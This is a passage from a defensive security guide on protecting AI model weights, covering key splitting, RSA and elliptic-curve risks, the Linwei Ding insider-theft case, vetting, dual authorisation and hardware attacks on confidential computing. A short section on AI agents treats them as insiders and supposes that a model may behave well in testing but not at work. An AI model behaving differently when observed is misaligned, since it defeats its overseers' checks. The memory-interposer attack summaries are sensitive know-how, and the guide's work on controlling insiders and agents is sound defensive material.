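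The method hides the key in a curve. Two points are not enough to fix a parabola, but three are. Suppose the key is 7 and the owner picks the curve

*y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

The custodians get the points at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where *y* is 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The key is the height of the curve at *x* = 0. The first three custodians can calculate it as

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

A parabola through two given points can cross *x* = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, so that two shares don't narrow down the possible values.

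The owner has to choose how many custodians are needed. If each one is reachable 90% of the time, the chance that at least three of five are reachable is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

If a thief has an independent 1% chance of stealing each share, the same calculation gives about a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing three or more. A higher threshold would lower the risk of theft but raise the risk of losing the key.

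| Shares needed | Owner can use the key | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

Even experts make the mistake of requiring every share of a split key. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not read its election results because the system needed key shares from all three trustees and one had lost his. The association reran the election and required only two shares.

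The theft figures hold only if each share's risk of theft is independent of the others. If all five custodians keep their shares in the same office safe, and a burglar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it, the key is about 100 times less secure than the table shows. Custodians should live in different places and store their shares in different ways. They should combine the shares inside a hardware security module, because an ordinary laptop would briefly hold the complete key.

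When a custodian leaves, the owner should issue a new set of shares and destroy the old ones. Three people with old shares can still recover the key, so if any old shares might survive, the owner has to replace the master key itself.

### How long a key has to be

The security of RSA, a widely used method for signatures and encryption, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers multiplied to make a public key. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026), which is equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running throughout.

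Many older devices rely on 1024-bit keys. The work needed by the best published factoring method grows approximately as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where *N* is the number to factor. By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or 900 GPU-years. A fleet of 10,000 processors would need about a month. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the cost is around $16 million, and less for a company with idle machines. The estimate is rough because larger numbers also need more memory, but it agrees with Weis's own warning, reported by Ivezic, that 1024-bit keys are now within reach of many organisations with large fleets.

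A 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work to break as the 896-bit one, so it remains out of reach by this method. But key lengths are not comparable between types of encryption. *New RSA number factored* calculates that the previous record, an 862-bit RSA key, was only about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key, which an attacker has to find by trying every possible value.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November 2026 the agents found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing cost and four billion queries for one forgery. The queries are presumably signature requests to the device that holds the key. At 1,000 a second they would take 46 days,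 so a daily limit on signatures would stop this version of the attack.

Factoring 1024-bit keys threatens older smart cards that log staff in to computers, and most of all firmware, the built-in software of devices such as door controllers and robots. Most door badges are unaffected because they use fixed numbers or symmetric keys. An attacker is unlikely to spend $16 million to copy one engineer's card. But if a manufacturer signs updates for a million devices with one 1024-bit key, whoever factors that key can make malicious updates that all the devices accept.

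Owners should ask suppliers which keys their cards and firmware use. Some devices have the public key permanently built in, so no update can replace it. Until owners can replace such a device, they should keep it on an isolated network and allow updates only from someone standing next to it.

### A new doubt about elliptic curves

Security keys and passkeys usually sign with P-256, a method based on elliptic curves that gives similar security to RSA with much shorter keys. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to resist quantum computers. In a release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems already in use.

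The NSA did not name the weak method. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the advisory tells operators to look for them but still permits a longer curve, P-384. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) is less sure, since the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384. Garrett (*What do we do with keys?*, 2026) similarly points out that a method isn't necessarily insecure because the NSA's list omits it.

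Google's reaction makes Valsorda's reading more plausible. A day after the advisory, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will reject website certificates that depend on an issuer's P-256 key. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google gave no technical reason and that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was "no immediate threat". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had not learned the details. AI laboratories are valuable targets, and *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) reports that Mozilla thinks well-resourced states may already pose a narrow threat to such targets.

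Staff should keep using their current security keys. Forging a login would probably require a rare capability and a copy of the employee's public key, whereas anyone with a fake web page can steal a password. Meanwhile, the company should list everything that relies on P-256, which may be more than expected. Hurst (2026) found in *Where else does P-256 live?* that 21 of the 24 current root keys behind mobile driving licences use it.

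New purchases need more care, because a door reader may stay on the wall for 15 years. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Buyers should insist on equipment whose cryptographic method can be changed by an update. They may need to change it more than once, since Schneier notes that the post-quantum methods are also relatively new. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack is far too slow to threaten keys of normal size, but the company said it had lowered its long-term confidence in that type of mathematics (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

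### Renewal and revocation

Changing methods means reissuing everyone's credentials, which is easier for a company that already renews them regularly. Without regular renewal, attackers can also use keys that should have been retired. In 2023, Chinese hackers forged logins and read email at 22 organisations using a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired in 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and had not yet automated it.

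Renewal is a good time to check whether the holder still needs access. Managers tend to approve long lists of permissions without reading them, so letting unused ones expire automatically works better. A contractor's badge should stop working on the last day of the contract even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

If a door controller downloads the list of cancelled badges only once a night, a stolen badge will work for another 12 hours on average after the employee reports it. The company can get earlier reports by making reporting easy and never punishing people for it, since an employee who expects a reprimand may spend the weekend looking for the badge before reporting it missing.

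When an employee leaves, the company has to revoke their badge, accounts, open sessions and any keys they created for programs. The programs are easy to forget. An engineer may have set up a nightly job with their own login, and if revoking it stops the job, colleagues will be tempted to turn the account back on. Moving such jobs to service accounts beforehand avoids this. After a break-in, the order in which staff revoke access also matters, because an intruder who still has an open session can create new credentials.

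### Signs of misuse

Stolen credentials pass the normal checks, so the owner has to look for signs of use that doesn't fit the real holder. Most of these signs can also have innocent causes.

| Sign | Possible misuse | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A badge opens doors in two distant buildings within minutes | Someone copied the badge | A wrong clock in a door controller, or a colleague who borrowed the badge | Camera footage at both doors |
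| A login at an office desk with no building entry | A thief using the employee's password | The employee followed a colleague in, or connected to the desk computer from home | A call to the employee on a known number |
| A session moves to another country | Someone stole the session token | A change of network or a company connection that routes traffic abroad | Whether the laptop is the same |
| A service account reads files it has never used | An intruder has its key | A software update or a new backup job | The list of planned changes |
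| Someone tries a cancelled key | A thief testing old credentials | A forgotten program that still has the key | The machine that sent the request |

Innocent causes usually trigger far more missing-entry alarms than thefts do. If a site has 2,000 employees and 0.5% of them trigger the alarm on a normal day, there will be ten false alarms a day, or about 220 in a month of 22 working days. If there is one theft a month, fewer than one alarm in 200 is genuine, and guards will soon stop investigating them.

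Requiring two signs on the same day reduces false alarms. If unusual downloads also occur among 0.5% of employees each day, and the two signs are independent, only about one innocent employee a month will trigger both on the same day. An alarm is then about as likely to be real as false, provided the thief triggers both. In practice the signs aren't fully independent, because an engineer working late on an urgent fault may trigger several at once.

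A single sign should therefore lead to a mild response, such as asking the user to touch their security key again. That takes an honest employee a few seconds and stops someone who has only a stolen session. If two signs appear together on an account that can reach model weights, the system should suspend access immediately, even if this sometimes locks out an honest employee.

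## Limiting what one trusted person can do alone

Alarms for stolen credentials detect activity that is unusual for the real holder. They usually don't catch an insider, who logs in from the right laptop with the right security key to read files that are part of the job. The owner therefore has to limit what even a correctly identified employee can do alone.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands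 of chips work as one supercomputer, but the charges do not concern model weights.

Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and two-factor logins, and it restricted these documents to staff whose work related to them. It also had a data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs files leaving the network. Ding evaded this system by copying text from the source files into a notes app on his work laptop and uploading it as new PDF files. The system was presumably better at tracking known documents than at recognising their contents in a new one. Banning uploads to personal accounts from laptops that can open such documents would have been cruder but probably more effective.

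In early December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded them because he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently did not search his older activity until about 29 December, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then found the earlier uploads, which its own logs had recorded all along, 19 months after the first one.

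The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so after he had signed the statement. If an employee admits to one improper upload, the investigator should search the employee's whole upload history that day.

Ding also evaded the badge system, according to the indictment, by having a colleague scan his badge at the office entrance on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was in China. Google had an alarm for staff who badge in at one place and log in from another, so the scans could have exposed him if he logged in from China on those days. Google's investigators found the false scans by watching camera footage.

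A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts each of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding has appealed, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's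 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the sentence was light. By comparison, the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer who received 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology. A company can't rely on the threat of prison to deter its staff, especially those who plan to be abroad before anyone notices the theft.

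### Short access lists and divided duties

The cheapest control is a short list of people with access. Suppose that each custodian, meaning someone who can handle the weights, has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, whether by a bribe, a threat or a grudge. With 20 custodians, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

With five custodians it is 4.9%. Nobody knows the true individual risk, but a shorter list helps whatever the figure is.

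Restricting access to a short list of people works better for model weights than for know-how. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but RAND points out that research insights are spread through code, documents, messages and people's heads. Hundreds of engineers may need to read a chip's design to do their jobs. Google restricted access to its documents to a list of people, but Ding was on that list legitimately.

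Access lists also grow because people stay on them after a project ends. An owner can check for this by counting the people on the list who have not used their access for 90 days. If there are more than a few, managers have stopped removing names.

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. The person who requests access to a checkpoint shouldn't be able to grant it, and the person who copies the checkpoint shouldn't be able to edit the log of copies. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires code to be tested and digitally signed before it can run beside the weights, and bans interactive coding there. If different people write, test and sign the code, a dishonest programmer can add a program that copies the weights only if the others miss it.

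Small teams find it hard to keep these duties separate. For example, a programmer may get temporary signing rights while the only person who understands the signing system is on holiday, and keep them afterwards. The records will then show the same name for two steps that should have separate owners.

### Vetting staff

The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by its access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. All five levels use a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances.

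| Tier | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Somewhat deeper checks | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks again | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Reporting travel, working under dual authorisation |
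| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Interviews with the employee and referees | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern.

Rescreening matters because people change after they are hired. Ding's first upload came three years after he joined, at about the time a Chinese start-up was recruiting him, so even a perfect check when he was hired in 2019 would have found nothing. On an 18-month cycle, Google would have rescreened him about a week before that first upload and then not again until November 2023. On a 13-month cycle, Google would have checked him in August 2022, soon after the start-up offered him a job, and in September 2023, when he was already running his own company.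 A search of Chinese company records during that second check might have found the company.

The shorter cycle makes less difference on average than this example suggests. If an employee becomes disloyal at a random moment, the next check is on average nine months away with the longer cycle and six and a half with the shorter one. Both waits are far longer than the afternoon someone needs to copy a file, so rescreening works best against slow changes such as debt, a second job or a growing grievance.

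Signed promises are even less effective at catching insiders. Google's employment agreement prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business, but Ding didn't disclose his. Requiring employees to report foreign contacts or second jobs helps mainly if someone checks the reports against outside records. The requirement also gives the company clear grounds to act before it can prove a theft.

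### Whether a company can vet people by itself

The SL5 task force calls its tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but lists whether they are strong enough as an open question. A private employer can check court records, past jobs and references, but not what an intelligence service knows about an applicant's contacts. American law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors. A company is unlikely to detect a recruit whose background a foreign agency has spent years preparing.

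AI companies may soon get government help with vetting staff. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models, including through personnel vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that would include personnel security. The SL5 draft mentions classified contracts, information-sharing agreements and new laws as possible routes to government help.

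Clearances do not guarantee trustworthiness either, as Edward Snowden held one. It is also not clear that a government check would have stopped Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Ding seems to have wanted to found a company, which a search of counter-intelligence databases would be unlikely to reveal.

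Many AI researchers also fear that government vetting would turn into exclusion by nationality. Just Security cites a report that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but that the idea was left out of an executive order in June because the industry objected. Such a ban would have affected many leading researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

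Even fair vetting turns away honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are disloyal, and a check catches half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The company rejects five disloyal applicants and about 50 honest ones, and the share of disloyal people among those it hires falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Rejecting that many honest people is not justified for an ordinary research job, but it may be for a handful of custodians, because the company can choose them from staff it already knows and a rejected candidate can keep their present job.

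Private vetting looks adequate against criminals and disgruntled staff, but probably not against a state. It would be sensible for governments to help vet only the top tier, which would affect a few dozen people and leave most researchers alone.

### Two approvals for one action

Dual authorisation means that the system blocks a sensitive action until two authorised people approve it. An engineer who wants to copy a checkpoint submits a request naming the exact file and destination. A second person reads the request on a separate device and approves it with their own security key. The server makes the copy only after checking that the two approvals come from different people and that nobody has altered the request in between. A company can also enforce the rule by splitting a decryption key between custodians.

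With 20 custodians at 1% each, the chance that at least two are compromised is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

That is about a tenth of the 18.2% risk that at least one custodian is compromised. With five custodians, dual authorisation lowers the risk from 4.9% to 0.1%. Vetting strengthens this protection, since halving each person's risk cuts the chance of two compromised custodians to about a quarter of what it was.

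The protection depends heavily on who may give the second approval. The SL5 draft requires at least one SenL-5 custodian for any operation on weights, so the other person could come from a lower tier. Suppose each of five custodians can pair up with any of 50 other employees, and each person has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one custodian and one possible partner are both compromised is then about 2%. This is 20 times the risk of limiting both approvals to the five custodians, and slightly more than the risk of having 20 custodians. A company that adopts the rule should therefore also limit how many people can give the second approval.

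All these figures assume that one custodian's loyalty has no bearing on another's. A better estimate adds the chance *q* that a single compromised custodian gets the second approval in some other way:

risk = chance of two or more + chance of exactly one × *q*

For five custodians, this is 0.1% + 4.8% × *q*. The risk is 0.6% if *q* is 10%. If *q* is 50%, the risk is 2.5% and the second approval loses half its benefit.

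Recruitment raises *q*, because a compromised custodian can look for a partner among friends. This need not take a bribe, as the colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it a harmless favour. A foreign agency might also approach a whole team. Suppose it has a 10% chance of targeting the company, and each custodian then has a 10% chance of giving in. Each person's risk is still 1% overall, but the chance that at least two of the five are compromised is now 0.8%, eight times the original figure.

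Approvers usually start rubber-stamping requests, or approving them without reading them, when they receive too many. Someone who approves 40 copies a day will stop reading each request closely, so a thief only has to make a request look routine. The clearest signs are approvals given within seconds and an approver who has never refused anything. Security staff can test for this by occasionally submitting a request that should be refused. The better remedy is to require dual authorisation for fewer actions, such as copying weights, exporting them or unlocking their keys.

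Stolen credentials can defeat a two-person approval rule even when both approvers are loyal. If the same administrator manages both approvers' laptops, an intruder with that administrator's account may be able to approve a request twice. A help desk that will reset anybody's login creates the same problem. The two approvers need separate devices, and no single administrator should control both.

Having the system choose the approver at random also helps, because a thief then can't pick a friend or the least attentive colleague. If one of the other four custodians is in on the plan, the system will choose that person only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees the request and may ask about it. In its catalogue of controls, NIST suggests rotating the duty for a similar reason. NIST also warns about emergencies in which people have to act immediately, so one person should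 always be able to shut a system down alone.

### Two people in the room

Dual authorisation doesn't stop an engineer from pulling a drive out of a rack, because that needs no command. Two-person integrity addresses this by forbidding anyone to be alone in a protected room. The SL5 draft requires two SenL-5 holders in its Red Zones. They can't see what somebody else is doing to the same servers over the network, so a site needs both rules.

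Under a two-person rule, the second person has to be able to see and understand what the first is doing. Two technicians at opposite ends of a hall with 40 rows of racks formally comply, but they can't watch each other. The protection also stops when one of them steps out to take a call. Door records show this if the system counts people leaving as well as entering, and an alarm can sound as soon as the count falls to one.

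Staffing is the main cost. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten people at 35 hours each. Five custodians can't cover those hours, and expanding the list to ten would raise the chance that at least two are compromised from 0.1% to 0.4%. Locking the hall and leaving it empty at night avoids most of the extra hours. Another option is to clear some staff to be in the room without letting them approve copies of weights.

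The draft's escort rule for contractors also applies to every employee below SenL-5, so fully cleared staff may spend much of the week escorting colleagues. The escort should know the job, since someone who has never replaced a network card won't notice a technician fitting an extra one. A less expert escort can check the work against a written work order that lists the racks and parts involved.

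### Monitoring and what it costs

Monitoring eventually caught Ding, and it is the only control here that works against someone who only reads more than they should. In the SL5 draft, monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower tiers to intensive monitoring of custodians' activity on protected systems. NIST's catalogue adds human resources records, because some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues.

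Using such records is also the most intrusive part of monitoring. Disputes with managers are common and thefts are rare, so nearly everyone flagged for a dispute will be innocent. If staff learn that complaining about their boss puts them on a watch list, they will stop complaining, and the company will lose an early warning about grievances. NIST recommends involving lawyers and privacy officials. A reasonable limit is to use personnel records only after a technical sign, such as an unusual download, has given reason for concern.

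The law also limits how employers can monitor staff, and the limits differ between countries. In Germany, a works council that represents the staff has a say before an employer introduces monitoring technology. In December 2024, France's data protection regulator fined a property company €40,000 for filming employees continuously and taking regular screenshots of their computers. A laboratory with offices in San Francisco and Paris may need two monitoring systems, or may have to keep its custodians in one country.

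Monitoring can also make staff less loyal. In an experiment with 200 American workers, Chase Thiel and colleagues told half of them that they were under surveillance, and that half were more likely to cheat on the task. Cheating in a small experiment is very different from stealing weights, so the result may not apply. It is still a reason to monitor the protected systems closely but not staff's private messages. People tend to tolerate a log of every checkpoint they open, especially if it can also clear them when something goes missing.

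The people who read the logs are insiders too. They know which activity raises an alarm, and they may be able to delete records of what they did themselves. The logs should go to storage that the monitoring team can read but can't change, and someone outside the team should review the team's log searches.

### When someone leaves

Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 and gave 5 January as his last day. Google suspended his access on 29 December, but only because it had heard about the conference in Beijing. Otherwise he might have kept it for another week. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

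The notice period is risky because the employee still has access and has less to lose. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, Intel alleges that Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer whose job was due to end on 31 July, tried to copy files to an external drive eight days beforehand, and that Intel's systems blocked the attempt. Five days later, according to the complaint, Luo connected a different storage device and copied about 18,000 files, some of them marked top secret. If the allegations are true, the block worked but nobody followed it up, even though a blocked copy by a departing employee is a clear warning.

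Access to weights and sensitive documents should therefore end on the day someone resigns or receives notice, even if they keep their email until their last day. The company should also search a long way back through the person's past transfers. A search of the 90 days before Ding's resignation would have found his December uploads but none of those from May 2022 to May 2023. A one-year search would have covered only the last four months of that period.

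Some employers will find it harsh to cut off a loyal colleague's access as soon as they hand in their notice. Applying the rule automatically to everyone avoids implying an accusation. It also means managers don't have to decide whom to trust, which Ding's managers would probably have got wrong.

### AI agents

Most of the same rules apply to AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count as insiders. An agent should have access only to the files for its current task, and that access should end with the task. The agent that writes a program shouldn't be the one that approves it, and a person should give at least one of the two approvals for any action on weights. Two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for two people, because an instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the other. The nearest thing to checking references and interviewing is testing a model before giving it access,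 but a model that behaves well in a test may not do so at work. Monitoring is easier to justify for agents than for people, because recording everything an agent does invades nobody's privacy unless the agent is handling personal data. The SL5 draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models, but it does keep the experiments that AI models run in confined environments outside the weight enclave.

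## Protecting servers from someone who can touch them

Technicians have to open servers to repair them, and even under two-person integrity, a colleague may not notice if one of them adds a part. Someone who can reach inside a server can also get around controls that stop attackers on the network.

### What physical contact adds

Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, unless the owner stored the key on the same drive. It protects a running server much less, because the server holds the key in memory and decrypts files whenever an authorised program opens them.

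| Point of contact | What an intruder could gain | Does disk encryption help? |
|---|---|---|
| Removable drive | The files on it | Yes, if the key is elsewhere |
| External port, such as USB | A way to send commands, or to start the server from the intruder's own system | Only by hiding the files on a server that was off |
| Memory module | Data in use, including keys | No |
| Cable between chips | Weights on their way from one chip to another | No |
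| Baseboard management controller | Remote control of the server | No |

An intruder who starts a server from a USB stick can't read its encrypted files. But they may be able to alter the small unencrypted program that unlocks the drive, so that it records the key the next time the server starts. Encrypting more of the drive doesn't solve this, because some program has to run before decryption can begin. The server therefore needs a way to check that this program hasn't been altered.

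Memory modules hold the data the processor is working on. In 2008, researchers at Princeton University showed that modules keep their contents for several seconds after losing power, and for longer when cold, which was long enough to recover disk-encryption keys. *YAVIN* (2026), which proposes a more secure memory design, also describes the risk that someone taps or tampers with the wires between the memory and the processor.

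### The baseboard management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small processor on a server that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC can restart the server, change how it starts and install new firmware, independently of the operating system. This means engineers don't have to visit the site to restart a server, but an intruder who takes over the BMC gets the same powers.

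Altered firmware is also hard to remove. It runs beneath the operating system and can survive reinstalling that system or even replacing the drive, so a server that looks clean after a break-in may still be under the intruder's control. Companies that rent whole servers to one customer after another face a similar risk, because a customer may leave altered firmware behind for the next. They can reduce this risk by reinstalling all firmware from a trusted copy between customers.

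A strong password doesn't always protect a BMC. In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login in AMI's widely used BMC software. By June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added it to its list of flaws that attackers were already using. AMI had released an update, and owners who kept their BMCs on a separate network were much less exposed before they installed it.

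### From start-up to the decryption key

A root of trust is a hardware component that holds a device's identity key and starts the checks on the device's other software. Nothing else in the device checks the root of trust, so chip makers keep it small and prevent ordinary software from changing it.

When the server starts, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. An altered program has no valid signature and doesn't run. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the server should also refuse any version below a set minimum.

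The server also keeps a record of what it ran. For each program it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes, and combines this with the record so far:

new record = hash(old record, fingerprint of the next program)

If five programs start in order and someone has altered the second, the record won't match the expected value from that point on. Programs that run later can add to the record but can't make it match again, because finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible.

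Attestation lets another computer check the record. The owner keeps the decryption key for a model on a separate key server, which releases it only to a machine that passes:

1. The key server sends the AI server a random number, as a website does with a security key.
2. The AI server signs the number and its start-up record with a key that comes from its root of trust.
3. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.
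4. The key server compares the start-up record with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved software on that machine can use.

Someone who steals only the drive cannot reach the first step, and someone who starts the server from their own operating system fails at the fourth. A stolen server could still pass, so the key server should accept requests only from inside the data centre.

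Attestation usually weakens because of the list of approved software. If the list is out of date, every routine update locks out working machines, and tired administrators start approving whatever a machine reports. Repairs can also cause false alarms. Some of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, failed attestation after a repair permanently switched off a faulty part of their memory, because older drivers did not recognise the change. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability. But an operator can't tell from the error message alone whether a repair caused the failure, so staff should compare each failure with the repair records before approving the chip.

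### Confidential computing

Attestation alone does not stop a server's administrator from reading its memory once the model is running. Confidential computing addresses this by processing data in a hardware-isolated area of memory that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts this area with a key that it never releases. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.

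The protected area also has to include the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The processor and the AI chip encrypt the data and commands they exchange, and the AI chips encrypt what they send to one another over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips.

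To measure the slowdown, Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one eight-chip server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, running finished models was about 1–3% slower and training was 10–13% slower. With badly configured software, the slowdown was 30–40%. One reason is that each command to an AI chip took about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 without it. In a test program that sent 181 commands one at a time, each step took 141% longer with the protection on. Bundling the commands together cut the increase to 4%.

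If training loses 10–13% of its speed, a 60-day run takes 67 to 69 days. The test did not cover encrypting traffic between servers, which could slow training further. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they benefit if the slowdown looks small. Still, the slowdown for finished models is small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off. Whether to use it during training is a harder decision for a laboratory in a close race.

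### Where a model file is readable

Suppose a laboratory encrypts a model file before storing it, then loads it onto a server with eight AI chips. In the table, "plain" means the weights are unencrypted at that point, so anyone who can tap it could copy them.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Hopper with confidential computing | Blackwell with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
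| Storage drive | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Network to the server | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Inside the processor | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Processor's memory modules | Plain | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link from processor to AI chip | Plain | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| AI chip's memory | Plain | Plain | Sources disagree |
| AI chip's computing cores | Plain | Plain | Plain |
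| Links between AI chips | Plain | Plain in eight-chip mode | Encrypted |

The processor removes the laboratory's encryption with the key it received, then encrypts the weights again before sending them to the AI chip. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip's cores because these chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers. Confidential computing prevents other software on the server from reading them there, so the remaining danger is a physical attack on the chip.

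Nvidia left traffic between the chips unencrypted on its eight-chip Hopper servers to make them faster. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but equipment for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to obtain.

The evidence conflicts on whether Blackwell encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100's memory is unencrypted and reported that Blackwell adds encryption. Asad and Grunseid also write that weights stay encrypted in the chip's memory, but they leave that memory out of their list of encrypted boundaries. A buyer should get a written answer from the supplier. The question is less urgent for an AI chip's memory than for the processor's, because the AI chip's memory is in the same sealed package as its cores, and tapping it would probably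 take a well-equipped laboratory.

### The memory attacks of 2025

Processor memory is much easier to reach because it comes in modules that plug into slots. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to observe or change the signals. Researchers had earlier estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, which made the attack seem unlikely outside a government laboratory. In autumn 2025, two teams published three attacks that cost far less.

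| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Products affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | An interposer at a memory slot | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Keys that sign attestation reports |
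| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | An interposer at a memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel, other signing keys on AMD |

The cost of the Battering RAM equipment comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work. The upper cost figure for WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their own device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

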